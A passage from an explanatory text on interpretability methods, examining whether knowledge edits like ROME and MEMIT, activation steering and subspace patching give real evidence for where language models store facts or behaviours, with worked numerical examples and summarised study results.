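The 100% in the first column is weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact, because the search for v* is for any output that produces the new answer. It would succeed at any layer with enough influence on the prediction. The paraphrase and similar-subject results are more informative, because they show that the input at the last token of the name identifies the subject fairly precisely and that later layers can turn this layer's output into an answer.

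Neither result shows that the old answer came from this layer. Suppose that before the edit, this layer adds 2 points to the score for "Paris" and the rest of the model adds 10. After the edit, the layer adds 20 points to "Rome" and none to "Paris", so the model outputs "Rome". It would also output "Rome" if the layer had originally supplied all 12 points. The edit may even use a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use for this fact. Later experiments also edited facts successfully at layers where tracing had not located them.

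The Eiffel Tower edit also works in only one direction. When the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model writes about the tower as if it stood in Rome. But when asked about the sights of Rome, it writes about the Colosseum, and when asked about Paris, it still puts the Eiffel Tower there. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits have this limit, and that changing both directions takes two edits.

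The spillover rule explains the failure, since a prompt about the sights of Rome contains no token whose input looks like k. The failure rules out the simple reading of "the fact is stored here", in which one location holds everything the model knows about where the tower is. It does not show that the edit added a new answer while leaving the old one in place, because the edit has almost no effect on this prompt.

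### Old answers that come back

Better evidence about the old answer comes from prompts that do name the subject. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" when an edited model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the original answer when certain text precedes it. In their example, an edited model names the new US president correctly, but gives the old answer if the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

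They tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated, and a question like the one above. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B went back to the original answer. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later method. With each of the three methods, the edited model gave the new answer on every plain prompt.

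| Editing method | After a summary (%) | After repetition (%) | After a question (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing facts with ROME and keeping the cases where the original answer came back, so these rates do not measure how often edits fail in general. The rates do show that many edits can be fragile even when the score on plain prompts is perfect.

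A simpler explanation than surviving knowledge is that the edited model might have lost the original answer and be picking it up from the prompt. All three kinds of opening text either contain that answer or are about it, and language models tend to repeat text from their prompts. A researcher could test this by putting a third answer in the opening text. If "Is Emmanuel Macron the President of the U.S.?" made the edited model answer "Emmanuel Macron" as often as the original question makes it answer "Biden", copying would be enough to explain the result.

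Xie and colleagues found that some attention heads in later layers bring the original answer to the final token. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the original answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. They then decomposed the heads' output matrices into singular directions. Removing the most important 10% of these directions lowered the original answer's probability from 61% to 49%. The heads contribute to the reversal, but these results do not show where the original answer comes from, because the heads could be copying it from the opening text.

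Their results also suggest that the opening text weakens the edit itself. In the earlier layers, at the last token of the subject's name, the new answer was less prominent than on the plain prompt, but the original answer never overtook it there. The edit may be weaker because text before the name changes the input to the edited matrix, which reduces its overlap with k. ROME averages k over openings of only 2 to 10 random tokens, which are very different from a Wikipedia summary.

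### Undoing edits without knowing the fact

A test that doesn't change the prompt avoids the copying problem. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues restored original answers by deleting some of the edited weights. They trained a mask that has a one or a zero for each weight in the edited matrix, where a one keeps the weight and a zero deletes it.

Training rewarded the mask for making the original answer more likely than the new one. It also limited how many weights the mask could delete and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The same mask had to work for 3,000 training edits covering ten kinds of fact. Holmov and colleagues then applied it to edits of facts not used in training.

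| Method and model | Weights deleted from the layer (%) | Training edits reversed (%) | Test edits reversed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0 | 90 | 79 |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3 | 87 | 68 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8 | 87 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9 | 88 | 70 |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is more likely than the new one. Without the mask, this was true of at most 7% of edits. The GPT-2 XL results are probably close to the highest rate possible, because even in the unedited model, the true answer was more likely than the false one in only about 78% of the CounterFact cases that Meng and colleagues used. On a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's for 60–78% of test edits, depending on the model and method.

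The mask can only delete weights and was not trained on the test facts, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. The edited models must still have contained them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge more than they overwrite it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers attend to it too much, and it overrides the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size. The mask removed this spike and most of the extra attention that followed.

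When they also kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This suggests that most edits depend on the weights the mask deletes. The evidence would be weaker if a random mask of the same size lowered the success rate by a similar amount, since deleting a tenth of a layer's weights could make any edit harder.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, had already reversed ROME edits without training a mask. They decomposed the edited matrix and deleted its largest singular values, expecting a strong edit to dominate them. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the largest one restored the original output in 87% of cases. In Llama 3 this worked in only 5% of cases, and it took 15 deletions to reach 80%. So the edit often accounts for the largest singular value in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama 3 it is mixed in with other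 large ones.

Both methods give strong evidence that a ROME edit doesn't erase the old fact, but neither shows that the fact was stored outside the edited layer. The edited matrix is W + ΔW, so removing most of ΔW leaves a matrix close to W. In the two-number example, subtracting the edit gives back the identity matrix exactly. An old answer that returns this way could come from the layer that ROME edited.

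To find out where the fact was stored, the researcher could set v* to the layer's average output over many landmarks, rather than search for an output that produces "Rome". This average carries no particular information about the Eiffel Tower. If the model still answers "Paris", other parts of the model can supply the answer without this layer. If the model stops answering "Paris", and the same edit at other layers does not have this effect, that is evidence that the model was using this layer's information about the tower.

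## Steering, and keeping an edit within the model's natural range

ROME can override an answer by making one layer's signal far stronger than normal. Steering has the same problem, because researchers often add vectors far larger than any change the model makes on ordinary inputs. Most of the evidence comes from steering, but it is also relevant to weight edits because the two are closely related.

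### Steering as a change to the bias

A layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a bias b outputs Wh + b. Steering it with a vector v at strength m gives Wh + b + mv. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*, this is the same as replacing b with b + mv. The bias is a stored parameter, so steering at every token is a weight edit. Many current language models have no bias in these layers, so the editor would have to add one. Steering at only a few chosen tokens can't be reproduced this way, because a bias acts on every token.

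*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that an editor can't generally fold a constant vector into the matrix W, because the vector does not depend on the input. The effect of a rank-one edit varies with the input's overlap with the read direction.

The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), used earlier for singular-value scaling, shows how steering differs from a rank-one edit. In the table, steering adds (10, 0) to every output. The rank-one edit adds 5 times the outer product of the write direction (1, 0) and the read direction (0.6, 0.8) to the matrix.

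| Input | Unedited output | After steering | After the rank-one edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | (20, 5) | (30, 5) | (30, 5) |
| (4, −3) | (0, 25) | (10, 25) | (0, 25) |
| (−2, −1) | (−20, −5) | (−10, −5) | (−30, −5) |

A researcher who tried only the input (2, 1) could not tell the two edits apart. Steering tests what later layers do with a component's write direction, but it can't test whether the component responds to the inputs its label describes, because it adds the vector whether or not the component is active.

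Removing a direction from a layer's output, unlike adding a constant, can be done by editing the weight matrix W. If d has length one, subtracting the part of Wh that lies along d leaves (W − ddᵀW)h, so the change to W is rank-one. Amplifying the direction works the same way with the opposite sign. But amplification only scales what is already there, so unlike steering, it can't introduce a feature on an input where the feature is absent.

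### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert steering vectors into rank-one edits of individual attention heads and MLP neurons. For each attention and MLP layer, they take the average output on responses that show a behaviour and subtract the average output on responses that don't. The result is the steering vector v. Each component with output matrix W then receives the change

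ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ and k̂ are v and Wᵀv, each scaled to length one. The read direction k̂ makes the edit largest on the inputs where the component's own output varies most along v.

The component already writes ‖Wᵀv̂‖(k̂·h) along the steering direction v̂, and Steer2Edit adds λ(k̂·h). So the edit multiplies that part of the output by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the table above, λ is 5 and ‖Wᵀv̂‖ is 10, so the factor is 1.5, and the edit is identical to scaling the first singular value by 1.5.

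The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output on its average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The setting ρ limits the total size of the edits, and α controls how many components stay unedited. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, a component with g = 0.2 gets no edit and one with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1. A component that works against the behaviour has a negative g, so the edit weakens its contribution.

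Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods at equal accuracy on unrelated tasks. It beat the best of them by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Tuning may explain part of this lead, since the initial search covered 125 combinations of three settings and discarded any that produced degenerate text. The choice of read direction probably also helped. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with the component's average input or top singular read direction, the combined score for behaviour and accuracy fell.

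Their method edited a few attention heads for truthfulness and many MLP neurons for reasoning length, and they conclude that these components govern the behaviours. But λ comes from a formula applied before anyone tests the edited model. The formula measures how well a component's average output lines up with v, which is correlational evidence. The improved behaviour shows that changing all these components together gives control, but not that any one of them deserves a label such as "truthfulness".

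### Control at values the model never reaches

Che and Li separate four claims that researchers often run together when they label a feature:

- Association: the feature's activity tracks the concept.
- Control: changing the feature changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: giving the feature the value it naturally takes when the behaviour occurs reproduces the behaviour.
- Use: the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature.

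They examined the "unknown entity" and "known entity" features of Gemma 2 2B, which Ferrando and colleagues had published in 2025. The "known entity" feature is more active on names the model knows. An entity counted as known if the model answered at least two questions about it correctly, and as unknown if the model got every question wrong.

Association held up on 800 new entities. In pairs of one known and one unknown entity of the same type, the "unknown entity" feature ranked the two correctly about 75% of the time, and the "known entity" feature about 87% of the time. Control also held up on 400 questions about unknown entities, where the published steering raised the share that Gemma declined to answer from 33.0% to 79.0%.

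The steering raises the feature to about 118. Its median value on these kinds of questions is 4.8, and Che and Li never saw it above 31.7 without an edit. They therefore set it to two fixed values on 400 further questions, only at the last token of the entity's name.

| Value of the feature | Questions declined |
| --- | --- |
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (95th percentile of natural values) | 38.5% |
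| 117.8 (value reached by steering) | 49.0% |

The natural value added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), and the high value added 12.0. This comparison is fair because only the value differs. The published steering added 46 points, but it also edits the tokens after the name, which probably accounts for most of the gap between 12.0 and 46. Comparing 46 with 1.5 therefore overstates the effect of the range.

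To check whether the test could detect an effect at natural values, Che and Li used a direction fitted to prompts that told the model either to answer or to decline. Setting this direction to its average value on the "decline" prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

A test with alternative names gives even clearer evidence about the "known entity" feature. Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") than when it uses a rare one ("BFP4F"). Across 500 pairs, the difference was 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that improves the answers was therefore present at that layer and token, but the feature carried almost none of it.

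### Measuring sufficiency and use

To put numbers on sufficiency and use, Che and Li swapped feature values between matched inputs. Take a question about an unknown entity, c₁, and a similar question about a known one, c₀. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on them, and let Y(c, z) be the average rate at which the model declines questions of type c when the feature is set to z. The natural contrast is

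Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one, and removal does the reverse. Both scores are fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue starts by editing an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher then restores the feature to its natural value while the earlier edit stays in place. If the model declines at rate Y_U under the earlier edit alone and at rate Y_R after the restoration, then

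rescue = (Y_R − Y_U) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U)

Installation measures sufficiency. The larger of removal and rescue measures use, because either one can miss a component that the model relies on.

The autoencoder might have split the concept badly, so Che and Li also tested simpler directions, each the difference between a model's average activations on unknown and known entities. They tested Gemma on 148 pairs of questions. It declined 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, a contrast of 41. Installing the direction raised the number of known-entity questions declined from 45 to 56, a score of 11/41, or 0.27. Removing it lowered the number of unknown-entity questions declined from 86 to 61, a score of 25/41, or 0.61. The earlier edit had lowered that number from 86 to 64, and restoring the direction raised it only to 66, so rescue was 2/22, or 0.09.

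| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known entity" feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 subject–verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The samples were too small to distinguish any single feature's score clearly from zero. The interval for installing the "unknown entity" feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could account for a third of the difference between known and unknown entities, but not most of it.

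The agreement features help the model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Here, Y is the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's. Che and Li used new nouns because the published test set repeated the words that earlier researchers used to label the features. In a related test, random feature sets of the same size and similar activity changed the score difference by at most 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32.

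These high scores show that the tests can give a clear positive result, but the comparison with a single entity feature is uneven because the agreement set spans all six layers of a small model. Some of its features are in the output of the last layer, which the model converts directly into word scores. Writing the right values there could produce the right verb even if no earlier layer used the features. Scoring each layer separately would show how much this affects the results.

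### When sufficiency and use disagree

Installing Llama's known–unknown direction nearly reproduced the behaviour, but removing it did almost nothing. In Gemma, removing the corresponding direction had a much larger effect than installing it.

Redundancy could explain the pattern in Llama. If either of two signals is enough to make a model decline a request, removing one changes nothing, but installing one can produce the behaviour. The same was true of the two components that could each supply a German ending. If a model needs both signals, removing one stops it from declining, and installing only one has no effect. Gemma's results look more like this second case.

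Redundancy doesn't explain everything in Llama, though. If the direction alone were enough, restoring it after the earlier edit should have brought back nearly all the lost refusals, but it brought back only 13 of 50. The earlier edit may also have disrupted something else the model relies on. Later layers may compensate for edits, so the low removal and rescue scores could understate how much both models rely on these directions. A removal score of 0.07 is weak evidence that Llama doesn't use the direction, especially because the edit applied to only one token.

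### The same value written in two ways

The score also depends on how the researcher writes the value into the model. An autoencoder uses one direction to read a feature from the residual stream and another to write it back. Suppose the read direction is (1, 0) and the write direction is (0.28, 0.96). To raise the reading by 1 along the write direction, the researcher has to add about (1, 3.4) to the stream. Adding (1, 0) would raise the reading by the same amount, but later layers would receive a very different vector.

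For the "unknown entity" feature, the overlap between the two directions is about 0.28, so Che and Li had to move the stream about 3.5 units along the write direction for each unit of change in the reading. The weak effect of the natural value is therefore unlikely to come from too small a push.

The experiment compared two ways of writing the agreement features. The simpler method adds each feature's write direction in proportion to the requested change. The other searches for a change to the stream that makes the autoencoder read back almost exactly the requested values. During installation, the second method's error was below one millionth, compared with 0.21 for the simpler method. Both methods produced the right verb preference in about 99% of pairs, but the more exact method scored lower on installation (0.80 against 0.95) and much lower on rescue (0.56 against 0.88). Removal scores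 hardly differed.

Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's readings, so their input can be unnatural even when a reading is perfect. A weight edit can cause the same problem if it restores a labelled feature's usual reading but changes other parts of the stream that the label doesn't cover.

### How a push can work through a dormant pathway

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example of an edit that gets the right answer by the wrong route. A network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

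- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the units add up to more than zero. Its natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to the class B inputs is a standard way to steer them towards A.

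| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering succeeds on both B inputs. On the first, it succeeds only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Because unit 3 is a dormant pathway, this success gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises A. The steering vector is no longer than the average difference between the classes, so keeping the vector to a natural length doesn't guarantee that steering avoids dormant pathways.

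In real language models, steering vectors that work can be far larger than natural changes in activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Llama to translate from English to Spanish and Qwen to put verbs in the past tense. They started from prompts whose worked examples were scrambled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). The steering vectors were 26 times as long as the typical change in activations between a scrambled and a correct prompt in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. In the table, a score of 1 means that steering had the same effect as copying the correct prompt's last-token activations into the steered layer and all later ones.

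| Edit at one layer | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vector at full length | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Steering vector at natural length | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| Four other directions at full length | −0.316 to 0.085 | 0.175 to 0.665 |

In Qwen, three of the four other directions worked better than the steering vector, so the vector's success is poor evidence for a label such as "past tense". In Llama, only the translation vector worked, which is better evidence that its direction matters.

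The failure at natural length is harder to interpret. Copying the entire correct activation into that layer also failed, so the necessary information must lie partly at other tokens or layers, and no direction at that one place could be expected to work at its natural size. In Che and Li's test with alternative names, copying the whole vector worked but copying the feature did not, which is much more direct evidence against the feature. Researchers should therefore copy the whole vector first to check whether the place they are editing carries the information.

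Small edits can work when the model uses what they change. Shih and colleagues also trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and to write it down after each move. They flipped the internal value of one written state but left the visible text unchanged. The models then applied the next move to the flipped state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

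### Natural values in unnatural combinations

A feature can have an ordinary value even when the model never produces the activation as a whole. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive swapping creates such states for almost any shape of natural region. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost never exactly matches one that any prompt could produce. However, an exact match is a very strict standard, and a slightly unnatural state may lead to the same computation as a natural one.

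Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They added dormant pathways to four language models. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows which edits depended on them.

The distance between an edited activation and natural ones did not reliably show whether an edit had succeeded genuinely or through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures rated the planted-pathway successes as more unusual than genuine ones in only 21–46% of comparisons, worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes to the activation switch the model's choice, while genuine successes often need larger changes.

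A test further downstream worked better. It reran each edit while holding the later neurons within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test ranked the edits correctly in 82–100% of comparisons when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it ranked them correctly in 39–70% of comparisons in the three larger models.

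In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. This suggests that successful edits rarely rely on the most obvious kind of dormant pathway, at least on these simple grammar and name tasks. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases that involved only unusual combinations, so it can't show that such cases are rare.

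### Checking the range of a weight edit

A researcher testing a label with a weight edit should run the edited model on ordinary text and report how often the component's output falls outside its old range, for example the range that covered 99.8% of tokens before the edit. The researcher should also report this for neurons in later layers, since that is where Liu and Chen's check succeeded. Reporting only the size of the weight change isn't enough, because a small change to a matrix can have a large effect on an input that overlaps strongly with its read direction.

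Weakening a singular direction is usually safer than strengthening it. Multiplying the singular value by a factor between 0 and 1 moves the direction's output towards zero, which is within the normal range for any direction whose output is sometimes near zero. If the output normally runs from 0 to 10, doubling the singular value pushes it out of range on every token where it was above 5.

A weight edit can also install a natural value. Replacing W with W − ddᵀW and b with b − ddᵀb + qd makes a layer's output along a unit direction d equal q on every input. This q can be the output's average along d on inputs where the labelled behaviour occurs. For the agreement features, installing averages gave a score of 0.96, about the same as installing values from matched sentences. Unlike Che and Li's edits, this one acts on every token, and other layers can still write along d.

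Testing an edit at several strengths helps to separate the model's ordinary computation from effects that only a large edit causes. Xu and colleagues compared steering, LoRA adapters and direct weight edits in Gemma and Qwen, measuring how strongly the model preferred one of two opposite answers. With all three methods, the preference changed linearly at small strengths and then levelled off. General competence was highest near zero strength and fell as the edits grew. They attribute the fall to activations leaving the region the model learned to handle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) suggests that moving activations along a curved surface fitted to natural ones could delay this. On questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", this method gave more natural outputs than moving activations in a straight line.

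The slope of the line near zero can be calculated from the model's gradients. Guo and colleagues found that gradients closely predict the effects of small steering steps. Suppose the gradient predicts that raising a "German" component to the top of its natural range will increase the score of the next German word by 0.2, and the measured increase is 0.2. At ten times that strength, a straight line would predict an increase of 2. If the measured increase is 6, the extra 4 points come from a response that the model did not show within the component's natural range, and the researcher should not count them as evidence for the label.

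## Repeating the edit at places the label does not name

An edit that stays within the natural range and has the predicted effect can still be poor evidence that the label names the right component. Suppose a researcher edits an attention head labelled "truthfulness" and the model starts giving more truthful answers. If the same edit has the same effect at unlabelled heads, it would have succeeded whichever head the label named. The success rate at unlabelled places estimates P(effect if the label is wrong), the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Without that estimate, the researcher can't tell how strongly the success at the labelled head supports the label.

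### Facts that ROME can rewrite at almost any layer

Meng and colleagues chose where to apply ROME using causal tracing, their method of adding noise and restoring internal states. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME works better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly.

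In one example from Hase and colleagues, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the name lowers this to 0.001. They then copied the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at one token from the clean run into the noisy one. The tracing strength is the share of the lost probability that this restores, so restoring it to 0.462 would give a strength of 0.5. For each layer, they kept the highest strength at any token. For many facts, the strength peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model.

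They also used ROME to write a false answer for each fact at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should score higher where tracing strength is higher. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between edit score and tracing strength was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in edit scores a regression could explain.

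| Information given to the regression | Variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing strength | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

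Four variants of the edit give a better test, because their success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried to make the model give the answer it had given under noise, to erase the true answer, to amplify the true answer, and to force the model to give the true answer even when the name was noisy. They ran each variant with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The table shows the method for which tracing helped most for each variant. The choice of layer explains some of the variation in success, and the last column gives the share of the remaining variation that tracing could explain.

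| Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing | Share of the remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a false answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% | 1% |
| Give the answer seen under noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% | 2% |
| Erase the true answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% | 1% |
| Amplify the true answer | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% | 2% |
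| Force the true answer under noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% | 9% |

ROME's near-perfect scores can't fully explain the weak link between tracing and edit success, since tracing accounted for almost none of the variation even where success varied a lot. Tracing did best on the variant that most resembles it, which has the same noisy input and the same goal of recovering the true answer but little practical use.

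Hase and colleagues repeated the main analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the other facts were spread over so many layers that any edit would hit part of them. Adding tracing strength raised the explained variation only from 92.7% to 92.9%. They reached the same conclusion with another set of facts, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing internal states instead of restoring them. These results cover only short English prompts about simple facts.

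Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Editing would then test where an intervention can change the output, while tracing tests where information is on an ordinary run. The missing correlation could also arise because tracing is wrong about where the facts are. But ROME's success at nearly every layer doesn't depend on tracing. If we treat its average scores as success rates, the likelihood ratio for "the fact is in layer 6" is at most 99/96, or 1.03. A researcher who gave that claim a 20% chance before the edit should give it less than 21% afterwards.

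### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in a case that had passed a random control. They studied Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Wang and Veitch began by reproducing an earlier method called inference-time intervention. For every attention head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is truthful. They treated the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as candidates for where the model represents truthfulness. The edit adds a vector to the output of each of these heads. The vector points from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average output on truthful ones. They multiplied scores for truthfulness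 and informativeness, so a model could not do well by giving empty answers.

They then made the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Edits at the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

However, the comparison was biased against the random heads. The probes and the edit vectors come from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe also tends to get a noisy edit vector. An edit at that head may then fail even if a better vector would have worked there.

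Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit at each place. They paired truthful and untruthful answers to the same question and used a preference-training method called IPO, which makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the untruthful one. Training a rank-one adapter on the output matrix of every attention layer gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. They treated this as the best result any edit could achieve. They describe the procedure as fine-tuning the entire model, although the adapters change only those matrices.

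To restrict an edit to particular heads, they wrote its contribution to the residual stream as

(a·o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and training adjusts the vectors a and b. Setting b to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads limits what the edit can write.

Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads were about as good as training the adapters at all heads. Trained edits were often just as good at the same random heads where the simple edit had failed. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and edits at five of them matched the full adapters, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

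The "single head" edit is only partly local because it restricts b to one head but leaves a unrestricted. It can therefore read from every head in the layer, although it writes through only one. The result shows that truthfulness training can work by writing through any one of many heads, but not that each of those heads contains enough information to control truthfulness alone.

Wang and Veitch conclude that an edit's success is little or no evidence for a location. This holds for the sets of 16 heads, where random sets did about as well. For single heads the conclusion is slightly too strong, because 19 of the 24 did not match the full adapters. If a correct label guaranteed success, a success at a labelled head would have a likelihood ratio of up to 24/5, or 4.8, which would raise a 20% chance that the label is correct to 55%. This ratio is very uncertain because, with only 24 heads sampled,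 the true share of heads where the edit works could be anywhere from about 7% to 42%.

The heads with accurate probes did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. These heads may therefore matter more for judging given answers than for writing new ones. Wang and Veitch don't consider this rigorous evidence either. They point out that "localised" can mean anything from "an edit here can change the behaviour" to "this is the only place that matters". An engineer who plans to monitor truthfulness through 16 heads needs localisation in something close to the second sense, since changes elsewhere could otherwise alter the behaviour unnoticed.

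### How a direction can appear to carry a feature

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can work at a place that the model doesn't use. They studied patching along a direction, which copies one number from one run of the model into another. If v has length one, h is the activation in the run being edited, and h′ is the activation in the other run, the patch replaces h with

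h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on German text and (−1, 0) on French text. Later layers use only the second coordinate, and a value of 1 there pushes the model towards German. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it tracks the language but can't affect the output. The second is always zero, so we call it dormant, although it would affect the output if it changed.

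The vector v = (1, 1)/√2 combines the two. Its dot product with the activation is 1/√2 in the German run and −1/√2 in the French run. Patching from the German run into the French run therefore adds √2 v = (1, 1), which changes the French activation to (0, 1).

| Copied from the German run | French activation becomes | Push towards German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
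| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Overlap with v | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

Only the patch along v has an effect. The disconnected coordinate differs between German and French, and the patch turns that difference into a value on the dormant coordinate. A researcher who looked only at the result would wrongly conclude that v carries the language. Checking whether the overlap with v stays in its natural range would not reveal this mistake, because the patch sets the overlap to its normal German value.

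The same happens in any number of dimensions. Let v = (d + m)/√2, where d and m have length one and are at right angles. If the next matrix W ignores d, and m has the same overlap with both activations, then the patch changes the matrix's output by

½ (d·h′ − d·h) W m

The size of the change comes entirely from d and its direction entirely from m.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. In their test sentences, two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere, and John then gives something to the other, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads that detect which name is repeated and later heads that copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between them but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after the layer, each so that patching along it would make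 the model choose the wrong name. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates.

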